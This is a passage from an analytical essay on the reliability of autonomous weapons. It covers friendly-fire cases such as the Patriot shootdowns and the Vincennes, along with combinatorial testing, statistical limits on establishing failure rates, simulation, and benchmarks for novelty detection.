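- The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path fitted the software's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

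People had foreseen most of these problems individually. Procedures existed for an aircraft whose identification system had failed, but the pilot had to know about the failure to use them. A neighbouring battery relayed radio messages in place of the missing equipment. The operators were there to catch the software's classification errors, but they had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They followed their rules and fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

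The case closely resembles the invented convoy, as the software applied its criteria as programmed and each safeguard depended on something that another problem had removed. It also supports Arkin to some extent, since the crew fired in self-defence and an uncrewed battery could have waited. A mistaken decision to wait would still have had serious consequences, because the battery was there to protect ground troops from missiles.

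Afterwards, the commander of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification system with a ground or air controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit display a warning for every way the system could fail. The British were carrying out these recommendations by May 2004, when defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause.

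Within days, American commanders had responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher to "ready", but they left the batteries in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that in automatic mode the order would make the system fire. The missile it fired destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre reports that investigators never established why the missile headed for the fighter.

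Commanders had plainly foreseen that the automatic mode might fire at the wrong target, since the standby rule was meant to prevent it. But the rule worked only if the officer remembered which mode the system was in. The rule was introduced after one accident and played a part in the next, much as Wallach feared when he argued that every repair calls for new tests.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, makes the same argument about autonomous weapons in general. It treats their inability to cope with unusual situations as a design problem that operators can do little about once the weapons are in service.

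The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had also performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving Patriot operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Scharre writes that the Army has since corrected the problems behind the two accidents, but Hawley thinks it still does not fully understand how Patriot's surroundings differ from Safeguard's.

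More control helps only if the operator is alert when it matters. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Heller cites research suggesting that people under time pressure tend to accept a computer's output. If every crew accepts the same computer's errors, the differences between human operators offer much less protection than Scharre hopes.

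### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar with computers and displays, but the captain decided to fire.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which describes the circumstances that coincided. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The plane was 27 minutes late, was heading for the ship, and did not answer radio warnings. Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack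 around the Fourth of July.

None of this was strange in itself. The crew knew that airliners used the corridor and that the airfield was shared, and one officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight. But a crew member had picked up a military identification signal, possibly from a different aircraft, and announced that the contact was an F-14. The captain had less than five minutes to decide. In the last half minute or so before he gave the order, a member of his team reported that the plane was descending, as if to attack, when it was actually climbing.

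Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Heller therefore treats the shootdown as a human error caused by confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence that contradicts a first belief.

*The Fog of War*, a later history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, complicates that verdict. It reports that the Aegis computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet. When the captain asked about the old number, he received an accurate report that the aircraft was descending, but that aircraft was the American jet. It is hard to say whether this was human error or a fault in the system's design. The captain of a nearby ship, the Sides, had correctly judged that the plane was an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

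Whether an autonomous ship would have spared the airliner depends on the rule its designers had chosen, because Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. If the rule was to shoot at anything that approached and ignored warnings, the ship would have fired even with no crew under stress. If the rule was to hold fire on aircraft climbing in a civilian corridor, the passengers would have lived, but an attacker could have used the same corridor, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker might well prefer to.

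Crowe recommended that the ship's main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that the captain have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that Iran bore the principal responsibility. As America's most senior military officer, he was not a neutral judge of those questions, but his account of the errors is detailed and unflattering to the crew.

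### Fighters at the date line and a flooded power station

Scharre's best evidence that identical machines fail together is an incident that involved no weapons fire. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. A retired Air Force general said on television in 2007 that the pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii and that engineers corrected the software within days. The same fault disabled all eight aircraft, which might well have been lost without pilots on board who could improvise.

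The 2011 meltdown at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how one event can defeat several safeguards, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*. The plant had protection against earthquakes, backup generators, and 30-foot walls against flooding. As Scharre describes it, the earthquake cut off the outside power and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high, which went over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Engineers rushed in more generators and pumped water into the overheating reactors, but could not save them. It was easy to see afterwards that higher walls or generators placed higher up would have prevented the meltdown.

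The planners had foreseen a flood, though a smaller one, so Fukushima is only partly a case of an unforeseen combination. It still shows how a single event can disable safeguards that were assumed to fail independently. An attack that brings jamming and smoke at the same time can disable a drone's safeguards in the same way.

### Why the cases do not give an error rate

These accidents are on record because they ended badly. There was no inquiry when a Tornado's identification system failed and the Patriot crew waited. The cases therefore show that combinations of ordinary problems can defeat real safeguards, but not how often this happens.

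Stories in which a person prevented a disaster come from an equally biased selection. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more than five, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov asked whether the computer's report made sense, which the Patriot crew failed to do. But he is famous because his guess was correct, and one such success is as weak a basis for judging how reliable officers are as one shootdown is for judging Patriot.

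Even for Patriot, where the numbers are unusually good, the error rate depends on what one divides by.

| Two friendly aircraft shot down, as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| Patriot's 11 engagements | 18% |
| 41,000 coalition flights | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Occasions when a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft (millions) | less than 1 in a million |

Army investigators called the first figure unacceptable. The second is more useful to a pilot who wants to know the risk of one flight. The third measures how seldom the software, crews and procedures together turned a sighting into a shootdown. The Defense Science Board concluded that, with so many sightings, even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen somewhere.

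The same system also engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley says such engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly. A fair comparison would have to include the people those missiles might have killed if the Army had relied on slower, manual methods.

In the same war, people made similar mistakes that no computer caused. Three days after the loss of the Tornado, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another near Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. But nobody knows how many times tank crews and pilots recognised a friendly target and held fire, so we can't calculate a human error rate to compare with any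 of Patriot's three.

None of these cases compares how a machine and a person handle the same event. On the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries, people and machines worked together, and the failures came largely from how they interacted. The F-22 pilots were able to rescue their aircraft, which no one could do for a drone out of radio contact. Scharre prefers weapons that find targets by themselves but need a person's approval for each strike, though the Patriot accidents show that human approval can fail too.

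A better comparison would give crews and software the same recorded encounters, then count the wrongful strikes each makes and the real attacks each lets through. Researchers could do this without risking anyone's life, and could tire the crews first, as Heller would surely want. The test would still cover only encounters that somebody had recorded or thought to stage.

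## Whether testing can cover combinations of conditions

Testing software or crews in staged encounters leaves open what would happen in other encounters. Some engineers believe that a modest number of well-chosen tests can make a system's behaviour predictable, because most combinations of conditions reveal nothing new. Critics answer that accidents come from the combinations nobody tested. Twenty on/off conditions produce more than a million combinations, so both sides accept that nobody will test them all. They disagree about how much a feasible set of tests reveals about the rest.

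### Covering every pair with eight tests

Suppose the drone fails whenever jamming and smoke coincide, whatever the other 18 conditions are. Any test that includes both will expose the fault, so testers can find faults like this by testing every pair of conditions instead of every combination of all 20. A *covering array* is a small set of tests in which every combination of a given number of conditions appears at least once.

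A pair of conditions has four possible settings: both present, both absent, only the first present, or only the second present. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, which makes 760 settings to cover. Each test covers 190 of these, one for each pair, and eight tests can cover all 760.

The first test in the array includes none of the conditions. Each condition is present in four of the other seven tests, and no two conditions have the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is enough for 20 conditions.

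- Both are absent in the first test.
- Both are present in at least one later test, because two groups of four cannot fit into seven tests without overlapping.
- Each is present somewhere without the other, because the two groups are different.

According to a formula in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011), seven tests can cover all the pairs among at most 15 conditions, so eight is the minimum here.

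The convoy accident requires three conditions together (jamming, smoke and an aid truck with a mast), and eight tests chosen to cover every pair of conditions may miss that trio. But covering every trio doesn't take many more tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report that 33 tests can cover every trio among 34 on/off conditions. The same tests still cover every trio among 20 conditions if the other 14 are dropped. So at most 33 test flights would have put the drone over a convoy in smoke and jamming, a combination that might occur by chance once in 8,000 missions.

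The number of tests needed grows slowly as testers add conditions, but quickly as they add values for each condition or cover larger combinations of conditions. With 20 conditions of ten values each, covering every combination of values for any four conditions may take about 20,000 tests. An army could run that many tests on a computer but not as real flights.

Tests that combine many conditions can also hide faults. In the array of eight, the tests after the first average about eleven conditions each. If jamming alone makes the drone hold fire, testers cannot learn from a flight with jamming how the drone would have classified the mast. They have to check for each flight that the drone reached the decision they wanted to examine.

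### How many conditions does a software failure need?

Testing every combination of three conditions finds every fault only if no fault needs more than three. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) used failure records to investigate how many conditions faults actually need. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide added network security software. The table gives the share of failures that testers could trigger with at most the stated number of conditions.

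| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of the failures required a combination of more than six conditions. In one study, researchers planted errors in an aircraft collision avoidance program. Testing every pair of conditions found only 53% of the errors, and finding all of them required testing groups of five. The guide therefore describes testing pairs as insufficient for critical software and suggests covering groups of four to six.

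NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes this kind of testing as "effectively exhaustive", while acknowledging that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. That description is fair for the programs studied, but there is less evidence for it than the table suggests. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls included enough detail to count the conditions. A fault that needs eight conditions may also be missing from the records only because those eight have not yet coincided. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the failures remaining after long testing and use may need more conditions. In their earlier data, however, failures in medical devices already on the market were easier to trigger than failures in software still in development.

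One program that Kuhn and colleagues reviewed in 2004 planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Tests of every pair of inputs detected more than 80% of two kinds of flaw in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Nobody reported how many conditions had to combine to trigger the remaining bugs.

### Conditions that are missing from the list

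A covering array includes only conditions that someone listed. If the list omits the new kind of telephone mast, the drone can pass tests of every combination of six listed conditions and still attack one. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, find the same weakness in industry safety standards, which concentrate on hazards that engineers have identified, although a driverless vehicle can also meet hazards they have not.

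Some famous failures required only one condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, which caused a numerical conversion in the software to fail. The cruiser USS Yorktown lost its computer network after somebody entered a zero in a database field and the software tried to divide by it. The F-22 fighters whose computers shut down at the International Date Line are probably another example. Engineers could have found each of these faults with a single test that used the right value, without an array of combinations.

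The list of conditions to test also tends to leave out those outside the machine. At least four things went wrong before a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, and NIST recommends testing combinations of that size. But one of them was that a shipment of communications equipment had not arrived, and a tester who listed only software inputs would have missed it.

The order of events can also matter. If the drone detects the emblem on the truck before the smoke arrives, it may record that the truck is protected, but if the smoke comes first, the drone never detects the emblem. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that their method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. NIST has since produced a tool that covers the order of events, but testers still have to list the events.

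Even with a complete list, testers would need to know the correct response in each test, which software engineers call the *oracle problem*. A program crash is easy to detect, but a drone can attack the wrong truck without its software crashing, and its designers may never have decided what it should have done. Testers can partly avoid this problem by checking simple rules, such as never striking when both safeguards are unavailable. Checking that rule would have caught the convoy accident without anyone having to work out the ideal response.

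### Does the pattern hold for learned perception?

The 2010 guide suggests that so few conditions interact in ordinary software because most branches, such as "if the pressure is low and the volume is high, do this", depend on very few variables. Of 7,685 such branches in the software of five airborne systems, 74% depended on one variable and 99% on four or fewer.

A neural network that recognises vehicles in camera images has no comparable list of branches. Its answer depends on thousands of pixels at once and may involve tens of millions of parameters. None of the programs in the table were of this kind, so they give little reason to expect a perception system's mistakes to involve six conditions or fewer. Schraagen (2024) notes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that small changes to an image can easily fool such a network.

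The pattern might still hold for broad conditions such as weather and time of day. For example, a network might fail mainly in fog at night, whatever the season or type of road. Testing every combination of three such conditions would then be very effective. Researchers could check this by counting how many conditions must combine to produce each recorded mistake, as NIST did for conventional programs.

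Yuchi Tian, Kexin Pei and colleagues found a way around the oracle problem for such systems in *DeepTest* (2018). They added artificial rain, fog and blur to road pictures. A car should steer in much the same way whether or not the picture is slightly foggy, so a large change in steering indicates a mistake even if nobody knows the perfect angle. They found thousands of mistakes in three steering networks. Testers could do the same with the drone by checking whether adding a thin haze to a picture of an aid truck makes the drone classify it as a radar.

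### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Covering arrays are good for finding faults, but testers cannot use them to measure how often a weapon will go wrong, because rare combinations appear much more often in the arrays than in actual use. To estimate a rate, testers need trials in which combinations of conditions occur in roughly the same proportions as in real missions.

Suppose an army wants to show that fewer than one engagement in 10,000 goes wrong. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure would be 0.9999<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% after 29,956 trials. So if the weapon gets through about 30,000 trials without a failure, the army can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, because a weapon at or above that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so.

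Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed if none fails. At ten live trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. If one trial fails, the army needs about 47,000 in total to make the same claim. Even a weapon ten times safer than the standard would have roughly a one in four chance of failing at least once in the first 30,000.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this kind of argument in 1993 about life-critical software, such as programs that control aircraft. For a standard of one failure in a billion hours, the approximation gives three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for one machine. They concluded that testing cannot establish rates this low. They also argued that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at such rates. An army that runs different software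 in different drones therefore cannot assume that the versions will never fail together.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

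How hard it is to establish a weapon's reliability by testing depends heavily on the reliability required. To show that fewer than one engagement in 100 goes wrong, 299 trials without a failure are enough, and that many trials are feasible for many weapons. People who say that testing cannot establish a weapon's reliability therefore need to specify the level they require.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If testers replay 300 recordings a hundred times each, they have closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000. Unrepresentative trials are harder to notice. Suppose the drone never errs on quiet missions but errs on one in 200 during an attack, and that one real mission in ten takes place during an attack. Its true error rate is one in 2,000, five times the permitted rate. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials simulate an attack, the drone still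 has a 22% chance of passing without a failure. With 30,000 representative trials, it would have almost no chance of doing so.

The evidence can go out of date when the weapon or its surroundings change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, warned that every software update or change in the environment potentially invalidates previous experience. This warning is milder and more defensible than Wallach's claim that constantly learning systems are impossible to retest. Correcting the drone's battery display probably doesn't affect the evidence about its camera, but somebody has to show that it doesn't.

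Experience in service eventually provides far more data than any test programme. Another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion pointed out that statistics can show in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates. The regulator has the harder task of judging whether a new type will have a low rate too, before it carries passengers. An army likewise has to decide whether to issue a new weapon before the weapon has a service record.

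### Ten thousand rare surprises

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) why engineers may not be able to improve self-driving cars by using them and fixing each failure they find. Surprises may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a large share of them belong to kinds that are individually very rare.

Suppose one drone faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once in 10,000 hours, and another faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring on average once in ten million hours. Both drones initially meet a surprise every thousand hours on average. Suppose also that engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it appears.

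| Hours of testing | Rate of surprises left, ten common kinds | Rate of surprises left, 10,000 rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | almost none | 90% |
| 10,000,000 | almost none | 37% |

For the second drone, each fix removes one ten-thousandth of the problem. A million hours of testing would take 100 drones about 14 months of continuous flying. By then, engineers would have made about 950 perfect fixes and lowered the rate by only a tenth.

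A short trial that only counts surprises cannot distinguish these drones, because both initially produce surprises at the same rate. Testers can learn more if they delay fixes and check whether surprises repeat. Ten surprises will almost certainly include a repeat if they come from the first drone, but not if they come from the second. A test report is therefore more useful if it records the kinds of surprise that occurred rather than only the total.

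*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) likewise treats a seemingly endless supply of improbable events as a critical obstacle to making self-driving cars as safe as human drivers. But the table assumes that each fix handles only one kind of surprise. Koopman expected some help from engineers generalising from the events they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations. If each fix handled 100 related kinds, the second drone would face only 100 classes, each appearing about once in 100,000 hours. After 100,000 hours the rate would have fallen by 63%, instead of 1%. This is a good reason to prefer general rules, such as holding fire when a safeguard is unavailable, to a separate correction for each accident.

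More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman saw some hope in remote assistance, provided that companies get serious about how well it works. Remote assistance would not help a drone that has lost its radio link.

### Simulation and adversarial testing

A simulator that needs one minute for each trial can complete 30,000 in three weeks, and it can stage a strike on an aid convoy without endangering anybody. But the results are useful only if the simulated smoke, jamming and trucks resemble the real ones closely enough. If the simulator draws every aid truck with a clearly visible emblem, 30,000 trials without an error don't show how the weapon would respond to a truck whose emblem is hard to see.

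Most simulated missions are also uneventful, which wastes time. Testers can make dangerous events more common and then adjust the results to compensate. If they make attacks ten times as frequent as in real missions, each failure during an attack counts as a tenth of a failure. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car, and reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Speedups like this greatly weaken the argument that testing takes too long, but testers still need a realistic model, because they can make an event more frequent only if the simulator can produce it.

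In adversarial testing, people or programs deliberately search for conditions that make the system fail. Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues did this in 2018 by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. An image classifier mistook the sign for a different one in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. Ordinary driving would probably never have turned up that pattern.

Deliberately searching for failures suits weapons well, because an enemy will be searching for them too. Each failure found gives engineers something specific to correct. But when the search finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on the searchers' skill, and the result doesn't provide a failure rate.

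### The United Nations' catalogue of scenarios

Scenario catalogues give people ready-made situations to work through, so they don't have to rely on whatever comes to mind. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a large one for autonomous weapons, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026). It describes military operations on land, at sea and in the air. Some take place in a fictional war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and others in a conflict between Alpha and an armed group.

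Each scenario sets out a mission, its targets, possible uses of an autonomous weapon and the main risks. It also lists variables, which may include the reliability of intelligence, the presence of civilians, the environment and the state of communications. Every variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version, and users may combine variables or add their own. An adverse environment combined with degraded communications closely resembles the smoke and jamming over the convoy.

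A scenario with those four variables has 81 versions, and nine well-chosen ones would cover every pair of values. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend beginning with the baseline instead and adding complications gradually. That makes it easier for a group of officers and lawyers to see which change altered their judgement, but a group that runs out of time will have examined few of the harder combinations.

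The scenarios are "deliberately incomplete". They leave out particular weapons, national doctrine and rules of engagement, which users supply, and contain no legal conclusions. Engineers can use them to check whether an existing weapon could lawfully carry out a mission, or to work out what accuracy, communications or means of human override a weapon would need for a given mission. The compendium also includes the question of whether the autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect.

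UNIDIR scheduled four workshops with these scenarios for delegates at the CCW experts' meeting in August and September 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Discussions like these can reveal a condition that the designers left off their list, which no covering array can do. But they don't test the machine, so delegates may agree that the drone should hold fire in smoke and still not know whether it would.

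### Official guidance and the people behind it

The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and the department has published separate documents on how to do it. In December 2024 it issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing means trials under realistic conditions with the kind of troops who will use the systems. In February 2025 it added a guidebook on developmental testing, which engineers carry out while they can still change the design.

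A few months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 people to 46, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The office oversees operational tests, most of which the armed services run themselves, and reports to Congress. The cut left fewer independent people to check whether trials resembled real missions, though it did not halve the number of tests. The 30,000-trial calculation depends on that resemblance, which is the assumption outsiders find hardest to verify.

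Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put more emphasis on speed. It listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department should remove obstacles, and it set a goal of making the newest commercial AI models available to the department within 30 days of public release. Completing 30,000 trials in 30 days would require 1,000 a day. A simulator could easily run that many, but it is far more than a live firing range could handle.

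The goal concerns general-purpose models, most of which do office or intelligence work, and waiting years to adopt a useful program also has drawbacks. A person can correct a badly drafted report the next morning. But if a weapon relied on such a model to recognise its targets, testers would have to work out which earlier trials were still valid after each new release, and 30 days would leave them little time to do so.

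## Whether a weapon can recognise an unforeseen situation and respond safely

No test programme can stage every combination of conditions, so a weapon will meet some for the first time in use. Three safeguards depend on the weapon detecting that something is wrong: operating envelopes, general rules such as holding fire in unclear situations, and the American requirement to end an engagement or ask the operator.

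Engineers use the term *novelty detection* for methods that let a system flag inputs unlike those it was designed for or trained on. Most of these methods give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, but they differ in what they measure.

### Four methods, and how the convoy could pass each one

The simplest detectors measure confidence. Recognition software gives every class it knows a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

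share of one class = e<sup>its score</sup> / (sum of e<sup>score</sup> over all classes)

Suppose the drone's software can classify objects only as radars, lorries or buses, and gives a real radar the scores 6, 2 and 1. The share for "radar" is 97.6%. A new kind of telephone mast resembles none of the three, so its scores are much lower, at 3, −1 and −2. Its share for "radar" is also 97.6%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. A detector that raises an alarm when the highest share is low would not flag the mast.

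Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that low confidence shows only uncertainty about which known label applies. A familiar picture of two objects can produce low confidence, and a strange object can produce high confidence. They tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image-recognition models, setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

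Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. This can catch some combinations of normal readings. Suppose a drone measures its height both by air pressure and by satellite, and the two readings have a correlation of 0.95. One day the first is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the second is 1.5 below. Neither is remarkable by itself, since about one reading in seven is at least that far out. A common measure of distance takes the correlation *r* into account:

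d<sup>2</sup> = (x<sup>2</sup> − 2rxy + y<sup>2</sup>) / (1 − r<sup>2</sup>)

With x = 1.5 and y = −1.5, the distance is 9.5, compared with only 2.1 if the readings had been unrelated. The method works here because the two heights normally rise and fall together. But smoke, jamming and a tall mast can occur together, so the convoy doesn't break any relationship of this kind.

Distance also depends on which features the software has learned to measure. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. The distance detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one.

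A third approach is to compare several models or sensors and raise an alarm when they disagree. Models trained on the same data can miss the same things, and Li and colleagues point out that they agree more as the amount of familiar data grows, including on unfamiliar inputs. Different kinds of sensor are less likely to be wrong at the same time. However, smoke and jamming have left the drone over the convoy with only one working sensor, so it cannot compare sensors.

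Software can also compare sensor readings with what physics predicts, as adaptive controllers do after a tyre bursts. But this check would not flag an aid truck with a mast as unusual, because it moves as a truck should.

A much cruder check would have protected the convoy. The drone cannot detect the emblem, but it can detect jamming and smoke, so it could count how many of its listed difficulties are present and hold fire if there are two or more. With the earlier invented figures, in which 20 conditions cluster around attacks, two or more coincide on about 6% of quiet missions and more than 99% of missions during an attack. Under this rule, the drone would therefore almost never fire during an attack.

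### What DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested

The Pentagon has paid for research on this problem for years. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which dates from 2019, aimed to develop AI systems that could cope with an adversary's surprises, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in a system's model of the world. The drone's two safeguards relied on the implicit assumption that smoke and jamming would not coincide, so the convoy would count as novel.

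*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes how some teams invented novelties while others built the programs that had to detect and handle them. This made it harder for developers to prepare for a known list of novelties. One test setting was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) explains the procedure. A program played a long series of games, and partway through, the evaluators made a change that lasted until the end. The program had to signal when it was confident that something was new. The evaluators also compared how often it won before and after the change.

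*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's results from independently run trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. The team's detection score was 75% to 90% on one family of novelties and 32% to 52% on the other two. Its best competitor scored as low as 3% on one type.

Detecting a change and coping with it were rather different abilities. The program won about 76% of games without any novelty. On one type of change, its detection score was only 32% but it won 82% of games, while on another its detection score was 48% but it won only 29%. Some changes hardly affect the game, so missing them does no harm, while others make a player lose even after noticing them.

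These results are out of date because they predate today's large AI models, but the test's design is still instructive. The test was easier than a battlefield. Each change lasted for the rest of the series, whereas the smoke over the convoy may last only ten minutes. A program that missed a change in one game could therefore notice it in the next, and a late alarm meant only a few lost games of Monopoly.

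Researchers from US Navy laboratories and elsewhere have tried to bring the tests closer to military use. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues set out to match the programme's types of novelty to military ones in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), so that researchers could use the same measures of how well software detects and handles them.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests of novelty detection mostly use pictures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) draws on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The researchers found 655 pictures that belonged in none of the classes but had been mislabelled, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. With detectors set to flag 5% of familiar pictures as unfamiliar, the best combination of model and detector still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar ones.

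The test is deliberately hard, using only pictures that had already misled a person. One leading model accepted 65% of them, but only 17% of the pictures in another recent test and 1.2% of a set of plants. How well a detector works therefore depends heavily on how closely the new thing resembles a familiar one. A telephone mast that looks like a radar mast is a hard case, and so is an enemy decoy built to look like a radar.

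The best result came from software that compared each picture with the names of the 1,000 classes and with about 19,600 names, written by a language model, of similar things outside those classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the same software the correct names of the objects in the test, the share of strange objects it wrongly accepted as familiar fell from 51% to 6%. The software could distinguish the strange objects from the familiar ones once somebody had named them, but a weapon's designers cannot name every strange object it might encounter.

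A detector with a good overall score can also fail badly on particular unfamiliar objects. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, includes a task in which almonds are the familiar objects. The detector with the best average error rate on that task accepted 93% of pictures of rye flakes and 79% of pictures of blanched peanuts as familiar.

An unforeseen combination is closer to familiar parts in a new arrangement, which none of these tests covers. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on generated images of objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. Of 14 earlier detectors, 13 accepted between 81% and 99% of these images as familiar, and the best accepted 55%. The paper's own method, which identifies the parts and checks how they fit together, accepted 46%. On real photographs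 regrouped to pose a similar problem, it accepted 67%, while the earlier detectors accepted at least 75%.

This is the most direct evidence that detectors miss combinations whose parts look normal. The convoy case is still quite different, because its parts are conditions of the mission rather than pieces of one object. The new method also processed only 1.5 pictures a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 89 for a simple detector.

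Weapons receive streams of readings as well as single pictures. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained program was landing. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each run, leaving 334 time steps to detect them. The table gives the results for five faults, each with the detector that ranked it best.

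| Fault | AUROC | False alarms if the detector must catch 95% of faulty readings | Average steps before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings shuffled in time, so they no longer fit together | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Engine command sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movement gradually becomes exaggerated | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movement is exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 (no alarm) |

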